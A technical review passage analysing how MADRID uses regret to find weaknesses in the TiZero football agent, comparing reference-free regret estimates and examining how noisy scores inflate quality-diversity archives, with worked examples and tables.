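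The other search kept an archive but generated every new scenario from scratch. It did almost as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind. So storing the best scenarios was enough for the early progress, but the later improvement came from making small changes to scenarios that already had high regret.

In about 90% of the scenarios that MADRID found, the weaker reference outperformed TiZero. A scenario can count towards this share even if the reference fails to score in some of the repetitions. Overall, the references scored against TiZero in about 70% of plays, and most of the rest ended without a goal, so their average result was between 0.55 and 0.70.

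The search selected for scenarios in which TiZero does badly, so neither figure is the rate at which it makes mistakes. Each score comes from only four repetitions, so some scenarios probably entered the archive partly by luck. The other 10% of scenarios have zero or negative scores. They are in the archive because each cell keeps the highest-scoring scenario found so far, whatever its score, so an occupied cell is not in itself evidence of a weakness.

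In the published example, which used a late version of TiZero as the reference, MADRID filled the entire grid with high-regret scenarios. Regret tended to be higher when the ball started near the goal that the reference was attacking. The time limit probably explains part of this pattern, since a team that starts at its own end has only 13 seconds to reach the other end. A lower score in a defensive cell therefore doesn't necessarily mean that TiZero plays better there.

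The thesis, which appeared online in December 2025, repeats the experiment with the same figures and no new results.

### Two ways to get a score of 1

A single pair of plays can end in nine ways, with the following regret estimates:

| | TiZero scores against its copy | No goal in self-play | TiZero concedes to its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference scores** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **No goal in cross-play** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
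| **Reference concedes** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A regret of 1 can mean that the reference policy scores a goal where TiZero does not. The reference's goal shows that scoring was possible from these positions against this defence, so TiZero missed a chance.

A positive estimate can also mean that TiZero concedes a goal to a copy of itself, while the reference, starting from the same positions, plays all 128 steps without either side scoring. The weakness is then in how TiZero defends or handles the ball near its own goal. Samvelyan and colleagues describe this case simply as TiZero conceding in self-play, but the estimate also depends on the reference's result. If the reference also concedes, the estimate is 0, and the position may have been hopeless from the start.

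Regret measures only the first team's choices, because only that team's policy changes between cross-play and self-play. Suppose the second team, which TiZero controls in both, shoots into its own goal no matter what its opponents do. The first team is then credited with a goal in both cases, so the estimated regret is 0. MADRID can detect this blunder only in the mirrored scenario, where the reference policy replaces TiZero on the blundering team.

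A mistake by the second team affects the score if it happens only against the reference. TiZero's players always sprint, and its defenders try to block an attacker instead of tackling. In one scenario, the reference walks the ball slowly past three of them and scores, while TiZero doesn't score from the same start. The estimate correctly shows that the attacking team could have gained by playing differently, but the video also shows poor defending by TiZero. To measure how much of the goal was the defence's fault, an experimenter would have to hold the slow attacker fixed and try other defenders against it.

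Averaging over four repetitions mixes the two cases further. A scenario has a score of 1 both when the reference always scores and TiZero never does, and when the reference scores half the time and TiZero concedes to its copy half the time. These two scenarios may need different fixes, and storing the cross-play and self-play averages separately would distinguish them. Samvelyan and colleagues do not break down their 90% this way.

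The highest score mentioned is 1.75. With four repetitions, it can arise in only two ways. Either the reference scored in all four plays and TiZero conceded to its copy in three, or the reference scored in three and TiZero conceded in all four. In both cases, the remaining play had no goal. This scenario therefore combines a missed chance with an avoidable goal against, and the results are fairly consistent across repetitions.

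Samvelyan's thesis adds one explanation, attributing the goalless cross-plays to randomness in the simulator. Randomness surely accounts for some of them, but so might the second route to a score of 1, since a reference can earn that score by keeping the game goalless when TiZero concedes in self-play.

### The weaknesses

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring scenarios across all references and described eleven kinds of mistake.

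| What TiZero does | What the reference does |
|---|---|
| Passes to a teammate who is clearly offside | Keeps the ball, runs at the goal and scores |
| Shoots into its own goal | Counterattacks, often successfully |
| Blocks slow-moving attackers instead of tackling them | Walks the ball past the defenders and scores |
| Shoots from a narrow angle | Moves to a better position first |
| Shoots when a teammate is better placed | Passes to the teammate, who scores |
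| Shoots while sprinting | Stops sprinting before the shot |
| Runs back and forth with the ball | Attacks the goal |
| Leaves an attacker room to shoot | Closes the attacker down |
| Sends the whole team back while the ball is near the opponent's goal | Moves the lone attacker into a better position and scores |
| Hesitates until an opponent takes the ball | Shoots at once |
| Runs away from a ball it could reach first | Gets to the ball before the goalkeeper and scores |

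The researchers interpret the offside passes as a lack of deep understanding of the rules. More likely, random placement puts teammates in offside positions that TiZero rarely met in the full matches it trained on, so training gave it little incentive to learn what to do there. Missing information is not the cause, because TiZero's inputs flag teammates who may be offside, and the offside rule applied throughout those matches.

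In some of MADRID's scenarios, TiZero shoots where the bots pass to a better-placed teammate. This is surprising because TiZero passes well over whole matches. Lin and colleagues report that it made 19.2 successful passes per match, compared with 11.5 for the hard bot, and had 1.30 assists to the bot's 0.20. They had also given it a small extra reward for passes that led to goals. But a program can pass often overall and still choose badly in particular positions, which match averages would not show.

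The eleven descriptions may cover fewer than eleven separate faults. Constant sprinting explains the poor shots taken at a run and may also explain the trouble with slow attackers. TiZero trained against earlier copies of itself, and if they sprinted all the time too, its defenders would have had little practice against attackers who walked.

Some of the regret may also come from the 128-step limit. If the reference scores after 100 steps and TiZero would have scored after 200, the estimate is 1, although in a full match TiZero would only have been slower. TiZero's training gave it little incentive to score sooner, since the discount factor of 0.999 per step made a goal worth 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.82 after 200. The limit might explain some of the regret from cautious play in front of goal, but it can't explain the regret from an own goal or a pass that gives away a free kick.

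Running back and forth with the ball is harder to justify. TiZero earned a reward of 0.0001 for every step in which its team held the ball, but with the same discounting, holding it forever would be worth only a tenth of an immediate goal. The reference often scores from these positions, so TiZero is probably playing badly even by the standard it was trained on. Replaying the stored scenarios with a longer limit would show which of the other missed chances are only delays.

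## Can regret be estimated without a reference policy?

MADRID compared TiZero with 51 existing policies, but researchers often have no reference policies for the scenarios they want to score. This is usual in unsupervised environment design, where a program chooses an agent's training scenarios and favours those with high regret. The program has to score many scenarios while the agent is still changing, so most methods estimate regret from the agent's own games and its predictions of how they will end. These estimates have helped to train agents, but they are poor measures of weakness because most of them are about zero for a scenario that the agent always fails, even if a better player would always succeed.

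### Training a second agent

PAIRED, the method introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trains its own reference policy, a second agent (the "antagonist") that learns alongside the main one. A third program designs mazes to make the difference between the two agents' returns as large as possible. The designer gets no reward for impossible mazes, because both agents fail in them. The paper also justifies the use of regret by proving that if some policy can succeed in every scenario where success is possible, and success gives a clearly higher return than failure, then minimising worst-case regret produces such a policy.

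The antagonist's average return minus the main agent's is a lower bound on regret, as with any other reference policy. PAIRED instead subtracts the main agent's average from the antagonist's best result over several plays, which the researchers found less noisy. This is reasonable in a predictable maze, where a policy could repeat the best run, but it overestimates regret in a game of chance. Suppose two identical policies each win half the time, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The best of four plays averages 0.94, so the estimated regret is 0.44 even if no policy could do better.

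The antagonist also has to learn each kind of scenario before its result is very informative. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, when computation is limited, approximating regret more accurately means evaluating fewer settings.

*MAESTRO* deals with a different problem, which arises when the scenario includes an opponent. In self-play the opponent changes as the agent learns, so a stored regret estimate soon becomes out of date. MAESTRO therefore keeps frozen copies of past agents and a separate list of high-regret scenarios for each. The paper gives a small example of why the pairs matter, with these regrets:

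| Opponent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Scenario 3 has the highest average regret across opponents, and opponent C has the highest across scenarios. Choosing the scenario and opponent separately gives this pair, which has a regret of 0.4, and misses opponent A in scenario 1, where regret is 0.6. Scoring pairs avoids this mistake but still requires an estimate of each pair's regret.

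### Two scores from the agent's own play

Many learning agents include a value network, which predicts the return the agent will earn from its current state. Let $V(s_t)$ be this prediction at step $t$, $r_t$ the reward, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The surprise at each step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when things turn out better than the network predicted. Positive value loss (PVL) first adds up the surprises from each step onwards, giving later ones less weight:

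$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

It then replaces negative totals with zero and averages over an episode of length $T$:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t, 0).$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later prediction errors receive. PVL tracks regret only if the amount by which the agent sometimes beats its own predictions matches the amount by which the best policy beats the agent, and there is no general reason why it should. If an agent always fails a predictable scenario and its network has learned to predict that failure, there are no prediction errors, so PVL is zero even if a better player would find the scenario easy.

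Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with the highest return the agent has ever earned in that scenario, $R_{\max}$:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big).$$

MaxMC is closer to the definition of regret. It would track regret if the agent's best result were the best achievable and the network correctly predicted the agent's average. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, note that the agent may need many attempts before its best result comes close to the optimum. They also restrict MaxMC to tasks that pay their reward at the end, because $R_{\max}$ covers the whole episode while predictions made partway through cover only the reward still to come.

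A scenario with a single decision shows the difference. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the network correctly predicts $p$. If a perfect player always succeeds, the true regret is $1-p$, and MaxMC equals this once the agent has succeeded at least once. PVL is $1-p$ when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails, so it averages $p(1-p)$.

Wrong predictions can make mastered scenarios look like weaknesses, while scenarios the agent always fails stay at the bottom of the ranking. If the agent has mastered a scenario but the network predicts 0.6, both scores are 0.4, although the regret is zero. If the agent has never solved a scenario and the network predicts 0.1, PVL is zero and MaxMC is −0.1, although the regret may be 1.

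### What the scores track in practice

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both scores on JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting walls. The robot senses its surroundings only through distance readings. They took an agent trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random scenarios, 250 in each of ten success-rate bands. They then reran the agent on these scenarios and compared each score with the success rate $p$ and with "learnability", $p(1-p)$.

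MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that scenarios the agent had already mastered ranked alongside useful ones. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret. The experiment did not measure regret directly, but a scenario the agent has solved even once is solvable, so its regret is roughly $1-p$. A score that rises with success rate therefore tends to fall as regret rises.

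Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause, because an agent that sees so little of its surroundings cannot predict its return accurately. That would fit the example above, in which wrong predictions raise the scores of mastered scenarios.

They also examined the scenarios that several methods stored during training. Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps high-scoring random scenarios, and ACCEL also makes small changes to stored ones, much as MADRID does. Sampling for Learnability (SFL), their own method, plays thousands of random scenarios and keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$.

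| Scenarios | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, scored by PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR, scored by MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, scored by PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, scored by MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| SFL, all sampled | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SFL, selected | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The scenarios in the PLR and ACCEL lists were on average easier for their agents than random scenarios were for the SFL agent. Part of this may be desirable, since some random scenarios are impossible and a good score should discard them. But the agent had almost mastered the typical stored scenario, so anyone using the list to find weaknesses would mostly see scenarios where the agent succeeds.

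To test whether regret itself caused the poor results, the researchers ran SFL's procedure on solvable scenarios only, with $1-p$ as the score. This "perfect regret" matched SFL on single-robot JaxNav, both on hand-designed maps and on each agent's worst random scenarios (which they re-ran to remove selection bias). Each of the other methods did worse on at least one of these two tests. So regret works well where researchers can compute it, and the poor results come from the estimates.

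The same score did badly when the researchers allowed impossible scenarios, because $1-p$ is just the failure rate, which is highest in those scenarios. Checking that scenarios were solvable turned the score into a measure of regret. This check takes the place of a reference policy by establishing that a better result exists.

### Learnability as a substitute

SFL does not need such a check, because its score is never high for a scenario that the agent always fails. The table compares learnability with the true regret of a solvable scenario.

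| Success rate $p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ | Regret $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.05 |

This ranking makes sense for training. The factor $p$ is how often the agent has a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is how much it could still improve. An agent that never succeeds gets little useful feedback, however much room it has to improve.

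As a measure of weakness, learnability gets the most important case wrong, because it gives a scenario the agent always fails the same score as one it has mastered. It also scores a 5% success rate the same as a 95% success rate. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar objection even for training, since a setting with no successes so far may be difficult but still feasible.

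Learnability is also misleading if the agent's mixed results come from luck rather than its choices. If a coin toss decides the outcome, $p$ is 0.5 and learnability is at its maximum, although there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, success and failure. They suggest using the variance of the returns for other tasks, but luck would raise that variance too.

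Even a correctly measured success rate can mislead if the agent is pursuing something else. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, adopted learnability because of Rutherford and colleagues' results. Their program writes new scenarios for Craftax, a survival game that also rewards simple actions such as collecting resources. Without a bonus for the scenario's intended goal, agents ignored the goal and collected the easy rewards, so a low success rate did not necessarily mean that the goal was hard. The complete method improved the mean return by 17% over the strongest alternative, but this figure does not isolate the effect of learnability because the method has many other components.

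### Regret that no policy can remove

Even perfectly measured regret can be a bad guide. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent earns 1 for finding it and −1 for going the wrong way. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average. But the optimal policy for each maze separately earns 1, so the regret is 1 in both and training cannot reduce it. If ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, a search for the highest regret will keep returning to the T-mazes.

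The cause is hidden information. A policy that is optimal for one maze in effect has the goal's location built in, like a poker attacker who can see the opponent's cards. Comparing the agent with the best single policy for both mazes would give a regret of zero. A reference policy does not remove the problem, because one that always turns left would beat a guessing agent in the left-hand maze. Learnability doesn't remove it either, because guessing succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum learnability score of 0.25.

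In one of their experiments, the agent must pick the one correct lever out of 64. In some scenarios it can see which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. In others it can't see the answer, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing then earns about −9.7 on average, while the optimum is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, the regret is never more than 2. PLR with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on scenarios where the answer was hidden, and it failed when the answer was visible.

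The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, first trains the agent on the highest-regret scenarios. It then sets aside those scenarios, along with any the agent could not tell apart from them, and repeats the process on the rest. In the lever game, an agent trained this way learned to pull the correct lever whenever it was visible. ReMiDi requires knowing which observations each scenario can produce. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their tests, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

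Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to have irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to imperfect estimates of regret. If they are right, better estimates could make irreducible regret a bigger problem.

### Newer estimates

Mead and colleagues argue that PVL and MaxMC miss hard scenarios because both depend on the agent sometimes doing well. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage (MNA), looks for opportunities that the agent had and then lost. It starts from the bound

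$$R \ge \max_{0\le t\le T}\left(\gamma^t V(s_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k\right) - V(s_0).$$

Suppose an agent's predicted return is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.9 when it wanders close to the goal, but it then walks away and fails. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.6, because a better policy could repeat the same steps to that point and then continue as the agent normally would. This reasoning requires correct predictions and a deterministic environment. In poker, the predicted return rises when a player is dealt a good card, but no policy can choose to receive that card.

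Because a learned value network can be too optimistic, MNA averages over shorter look-aheads as well as over the whole path. It also sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the scenario, to avoid rewarding impossible ones. Like learnability, it therefore also gives zero to solvable scenarios that the agent has never solved.

In maze tests, agents trained with MNA did better than those trained with PVL or MaxMC, under both PLR and ACCEL. The difference was clearest when some mazes had a locked door and the agent had to find the key first. On these mazes, PLR did extremely badly with either PVL or MaxMC, and SFL also did poorly. These results show that MNA selects more useful training mazes, but they are weaker evidence that it measures regret accurately.

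Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, kept PVL and added the error of a second network that predicts the agent's next observation. They argue that misunderstanding how a scenario works contributes to regret, as does misjudging its value. They prove that one component of regret is at most a constant times the prediction error. Because this is only an upper bound, a large prediction error does not imply large regret. A scenario can be unpredictable in ways that do not affect the result, and they acknowledge that the signal becomes noisy when the environment is highly random. *TRACED* also favours scenarios that seem to help the agent with others, judged by how far estimated regret falls on those others after the agent trains on them.

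After 10,000 training updates, agents trained with TRACED succeeded in 66% of attempts at twelve unfamiliar mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and a variant of PLR reached 65%. On a two-legged walking task, TRACED's average return was 90 after 10,000 updates, compared with 63 for ACCEL after 20,000. In a shorter test with three random seeds, TRACED roughly equalled SFL on a multi-robot version of JaxNav.

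It is unclear how much of this comes from the better regret estimate. In one set of maze results, removing the prediction error reduced the success rate from 70% to 40%, while removing the term for helping with other scenarios reduced it only to 65%. In another set, what appear to be the same two changes reduced it to 60% and 50% respectively, so the second change mattered more.

*PACE* (2026) scores a scenario by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters, instead of estimating regret. This measures learning progress, so it doesn't apply directly to a frozen target policy, whose parameters never change. A researcher could, however, train a copy of the policy.

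### From mazes to games

Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which one agent acts alone, the best result is obvious, and a path search can show whether that result is possible. Competitive games have none of these properties. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the target plays each move a third of the time in one scenario and always plays rock in another. In both scenarios, it plays against a copy of itself, and its value network correctly predicts an average return of 0.

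| Target's play | True regret | MaxMC | PVL | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Always rock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores rank the scenarios in the wrong order. The randomising player sometimes beats its copy by luck, and these wins look like room for improvement. The player who always chooses rock draws every game, so its results don't show that paper would win every time. Correct predictions do not help, because the missing information is what a different policy would earn.

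Evidence from multi-agent settings is limited. Rutherford and colleagues tested four robots sharing a map, where PLR and ACCEL did no better than random scenarios and SFL outperformed all three. The robots had to avoid each other but were not competing. They left out perfect regret because it is hard to measure in that setting. *MAESTRO* used two competitive games, car racing and a form of laser tag, and trained stronger agents than the methods it was compared with. This supports using estimated regret to choose what an agent practises, but it doesn't establish how accurate the estimates are.

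The shortcuts also save less for a frozen target than they do in training. Half of MADRID's games are already self-play, so a score based only on self-play would save at most the other half. PVL, MaxMC and MNA need access to the target's value network, which MADRID does not need.

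## How much does keeping the highest noisy score inflate the result?

MADRID's regret estimate for a scenario chosen in advance is, on average, no higher than the true regret. But MADRID scores many scenarios and keeps the highest scorer in each cell, and with only four plays per side, a scenario can score highly by luck. In the example below, the scores that are kept average about 0.9 even though the true regret is zero in every scenario. Playing the stored scenarios again gives an estimate without this inflation, and a rough check for MADRID would take about 3% more plays.

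### Why selection breaks the lower bound

Luck raises some estimates and lowers others. For one fixed scenario these errors cancel out on average, but they no longer cancel when a search takes the maximum over several scenarios, because the lucky ones are more likely to win:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat{R}(\theta_i)\Big] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}(\theta_i)\big].$$

The gap tends to be widest when the scenarios have similar true regret, since luck then decides which one wins.

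Suppose the reference and the target are equally good in every scenario and no other policy could do better, so the true regret is zero. In each play, the first team scores with probability 0.2, concedes with probability 0.2, and otherwise there is no goal. One result then has a variance of 0.4. Subtracting a self-play result from a cross-play result doubles the variance to 0.8, and averaging four such differences divides it by four. The standard deviation of the estimated regret is

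$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 + 0.4}{4}} \approx 0.45.$$

A single estimate averages zero. The highest of 30 independent estimates averages about 0.9, and about half the time it is 1 or more.

MADRID tried roughly 30 candidates per cell if it tested one scenario per iteration and spread them evenly (5,000 iterations over 160 cells gives 31). The real number may be higher, because Samvelyan and colleagues used four "emitters", the search components that propose new scenarios. If each proposed one scenario per iteration, MADRID would have tried 125 candidates per cell, and the highest would average 1.1.

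Playing each scenario more times reduces the inflation, but slowly. Flageat and Cully (2020) point out in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* that evaluating something $N$ times divides the standard deviation only by $\sqrt{N}$. The table applies this to the example. Ideally, every number in its last column would be zero.

| Plays per side | Standard deviation of one estimate | Average of the highest of 30 |
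|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

The inflation also depends on how often goals occur. If every play ended in a goal and each side were equally likely to score, the highest of 30 four-play estimates would average 1.4 instead of 0.9. A search for high scores will therefore tend to pick scenarios with unpredictable outcomes, even if the target plays no worse in them.

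A lucky score can also keep a real weakness out of the archive. Suppose a scenario with zero true regret enters a cell with a lucky score of 1. The search then tries another scenario, where the reference scores 60% of the time and concedes 10%, while the target's self-play is as before. This scenario's true regret is 0.5, but MADRID never re-tests the occupant, and the new scenario has only an 8% chance of scoring above 1 and replacing it.

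### How much of MADRID's result could be luck?

The MADRID paper and its appendices don't describe re-evaluating the archive on fresh plays, so the reported regret and scoring rates probably come from the same plays that got the scenarios into the archive. If so, selection has inflated these figures by an unknown amount.

In the zero-regret example, a single estimate has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of reaching 1.75, MADRID's highest reported score, but a search that tests 5,000 scenarios has a 27% chance of finding at least one score that high by luck. The chance is higher if the search tests several scenarios per iteration. The example assumes two roughly equal policies, which is plausible here because the score comes from an archive whose reference was a late version of TiZero. The 1.75 scenario may well contain a serious mistake, but the score alone doesn't establish that.

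The reference outperformed TiZero in about 90% of scenarios. This is also weak evidence, because nearly every cell in the example would end up with a positive score.

The references' scoring rate, about 70% overall, is more informative. In the example, a reference that scores 20% of the time would appear to score in 49% of the plays the search kept, so luck alone would produce a rate well below 70%. Luck could produce 70% if each side scored in about 35% of ordinary plays, but then seven in ten ordinary plays would end in a goal within 13 seconds. That seems high for random positions, though perhaps not for positions with the ball close to a goal.

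MADRID's lead over the search that generated every scenario from scratch is better evidence that high scores aren't only luck. If they were, slightly changing a high-scoring scenario would be no more promising than generating a new random one, and MADRID would have had no lead. The modified copies must therefore keep something that helped the originals score highly. Part of this could be unpredictability, which raises the highest score without raising the true regret, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

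The videos are the most convincing evidence that the weaknesses are real. They show TiZero shooting at its own goal and passing to a teammate who is clearly offside. Luck can decide whether a shot goes in, but it doesn't explain those choices. Samvelyan and colleagues also describe habits that don't depend on one lucky play, such as sprinting all the time. The videos don't show how often each mistake happens, and they cover only a selection of the highest-ranking scenarios, so they don't establish that most of the archive is sound.

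A direct test would be to run MADRID with TiZero as its own reference. Two copies of the same policy have the same expected result in every scenario, so any positive average in the finished archive would be due to selection. Researchers could then compare that average with the scores for the other references.

### What noise does to an archive

Researchers who use quality-diversity search to design robot controllers have studied this problem for several years. Their searches usually store controllers instead of scenarios, but the rule for replacing an occupant is the same. They call overrated occupants "lucky" and measure the effect of these occupants by evaluating everything in the finished archive many more times. They then use the new scores to build a corrected archive, with each controller moved to the cell where it belongs.

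In their 2020 experiments, Flageat and Cully added random noise to three tasks: a standard mathematical test function, a simulated arm with eight joints, and a six-legged walking robot. They re-evaluated each cell 50 times. With plain MAP-Elites, fewer than 20% of the stored solutions were in the right cell.

That figure doesn't apply to MADRID. The robot's cell depended on where it ended up, which the noise affected. MADRID assigns scenarios to cells by where the ball starts, which is known exactly, so every scenario is in the right cell and only its score is uncertain. If MADRID instead sorted scenarios by what happened during play, such as the number of passes, noise would affect both the cell and the score.

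*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) measured how much scores fell on re-evaluation in four walking tasks. The only noise was in the robot's starting posture, which could make some controllers fall over. After 50 re-evaluations, every method's total score across the archive was lower than the total recorded during the search. Plain MAP-Elites lost a larger share of its score than a version that averaged ten evaluations before storing a controller.

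The best single score in the archive also fell. PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses a learned value estimate to improve half of its new controllers, lost less than 20% on all four tasks and less than 5% on two. Plain MAP-Elites lost significantly more on every task. PGA-MAP-Elites has no special rule for handling lucky scores, so the inflation can depend on how a search proposes candidates as well as on how it stores them.

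Flageat and Cully (2023) report a more worrying result in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*. They compared MAP-Elites with a search that filled the same kind of archive using only random controllers. On a two-legged walking task, the random search had the better archive after re-evaluation. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing near-copies of the same controller until one gets a lucky score. MADRID also makes small changes to stored scenarios, so it could have this problem too. Its lead over the search that started from scratch doesn't rule this out, because Samvelyan and colleagues compared the two before any re-evaluation.

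### Testing more before storing

Evaluating every candidate many times before it can enter the archive makes lucky scores rarer, but it uses up evaluations that could have gone to new candidates. A budget of 1,024 evaluations per round is enough to test 1,024 candidates once or 128 candidates eight times.

In the 2023 comparison, Flageat and Cully found that this approach did surprisingly badly. At the smallest budget, 256 evaluations per round, it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. On the six-legged robot and a four-legged one called Ant, it was no better than plain MAP-Elites, and its archives contained fewer kinds of behaviour. They suggest that heavy testing at entry rejects controllers that walk only some of the time, even though small changes to them can produce good ones. They think it works better to admit promising candidates and retest them later.

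The same trade-off would apply to MADRID. With 16 plays per side instead of four, it could test only a quarter as many scenarios in the same total number of plays, or about eight per cell. In the zero-regret example, the highest of eight such estimates would average about 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the original settings. The scores would be much more accurate, but the search would have far fewer chances to find a rare mistake.

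### Questioning what is already stored

Adaptive sampling concentrates the extra evaluations on promising solutions. In the version by Niels Justesen, Sebastian Risi and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, a new solution can replace a cell's occupant only if it still scores higher after the same number of evaluations. Each time an occupant survives a challenge, the search evaluates it once more, so the scores of long-standing occupants rest on many evaluations. When Flageat and Cully reproduced the method in 2020, it reached results similar to those from evaluating every candidate 50 times, but sooner. It did so only when the method moved solutions that re-testing showed were in the wrong cell. Without that rule, it did worse than plain MAP-Elites.

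Its main drawback is that the number of tests a new solution needs depends on the solution it would replace, which makes the tests hard to run in parallel. Archive-sampling, one of the methods Flageat and Cully introduced in 2023, avoids this by re-testing the whole archive in every round and averaging each solution's results. It also keeps a few of the next-best solutions in each cell in case the top one scored well by luck.

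Deep-Grid doesn't re-test solutions. Each cell holds many solutions (50 in the 2020 experiments), and once it is full, every newcomer replaces one at random, regardless of score. The search chooses a parent for the next candidate by picking a random cell and then favouring the higher scorers in it. A good controller tends to produce offspring that also score well and land in the same cell, so its relatives gradually fill the cell. A controller that scored well by luck is less likely to leave such offspring, and a newcomer eventually replaces it. Deep-Grid put about 80% of its solutions in the right cell, compared with less than 20% for plain MAP-Elites.

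Deep-Grid relies on the solutions in a cell being similar enough to substitute for one another. On the 2022 walking tasks, where each controller had about 20,000 parameters, Deep-Grid's best score fell even further on re-evaluation than plain MAP-Elites' did. The method might not suit MADRID either, because scenarios in the same cell need only have the ball in roughly the same place. The positions of the twenty players and the regret can both be completely different.

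In the 2023 comparison, Deep-Grid did best on the arm and the six-legged and two-legged robots, while Archive-sampling and a close variant of it did best on Ant, the hardest task. Archive-sampling needs a budget large enough to re-test everything it has stored.

*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by spending a fixed 25% of each round's evaluations on re-testing. With a budget of 128, it tests 96 new candidates and 32 stored ones. It picks the stored ones at random, favouring those ranked highest in their cells, because a lucky score does the most damage there. It takes them out of the archive, adds the new result to their earlier ones, and lets them compete for a place again. Each cell keeps up to eight solutions, so a lower-ranked solution can take the top place if the score of the one above it falls.

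On the same kinds of task, with 1,024 evaluations per round, this method beat all the alternatives on Ant and matched the best one on every other task. Archive-sampling couldn't run on Ant at this budget because re-testing the archive alone would have exceeded it. Flageat and colleagues also added the same re-testing rule to PGA-MAP-Elites without increasing the number of evaluations, and it improved the corrected archive on all three walking tasks they tried.

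That last result is the most relevant to MADRID because it suggests that a search can use a quarter of its budget for re-testing and still finish with a better archive. But the experiments used simulated robots, and none measured regret between two game-playing policies. Goals are also rarer and more abrupt than small differences in walking speed, so a football search might need to use more of its budget for re-testing.

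### Choosing on one set of plays and measuring on another

Even if a search stores scenarios that scored high by luck, researchers can remove the inflation by replaying each one and scoring it only on the new plays. Those plays did not influence the selection, so their average is again a lower bound on the scenario's true regret.

For MADRID, repeating the original four plays per side in all 160 cells for one reference policy would take 1,280 plays, compared with 40,000 for the search, assuming one candidate per iteration. With the noise in the example, the new plays would measure the average regret of those 160 scenarios to within about ±0.07, which is precise enough to detect an inflation near 0.9. Measuring individual scenarios takes more plays. A hundred per side would measure the regret of the 1.75 scenario to within about ±0.18. Re-testing at the end doesn't recover weaknesses that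 the search replaced with scenarios that scored high by luck, which is the main reason to re-test during the search too.

Rutherford and colleagues use this separation when they test navigation agents. They generate 10,000 random scenarios, replace any that are impossible, and run the agent ten times in each. They then select the scenarios with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1%, run the agent again on those, and report only the new success rate. This score is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the outcomes in the worst part of a distribution.

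The second run can make a large difference. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario, so it has no particular weakness. If it attempts 10,000 scenarios ten times each, the worst 100 would average about 58% success by chance. A second run on those 100 would average about 90%.

The estimate from the second run is slightly too favourable to the agent, because some of the selected scenarios were merely unlucky in the first stage and displaced others that are truly worse. This failure rate is therefore, on average, a lower bound on the rate in the true worst 1%. Running each scenario more than ten times in the first stage would tighten the bound.

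The procedure found differences between training methods that did not show up in averages. On single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of scenarios, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better than agents from the other practical methods when each was tested on its own worst cases. In simple grid mazes, most methods also scored similarly on a standard set of hand-designed tests but differed on their worst cases.

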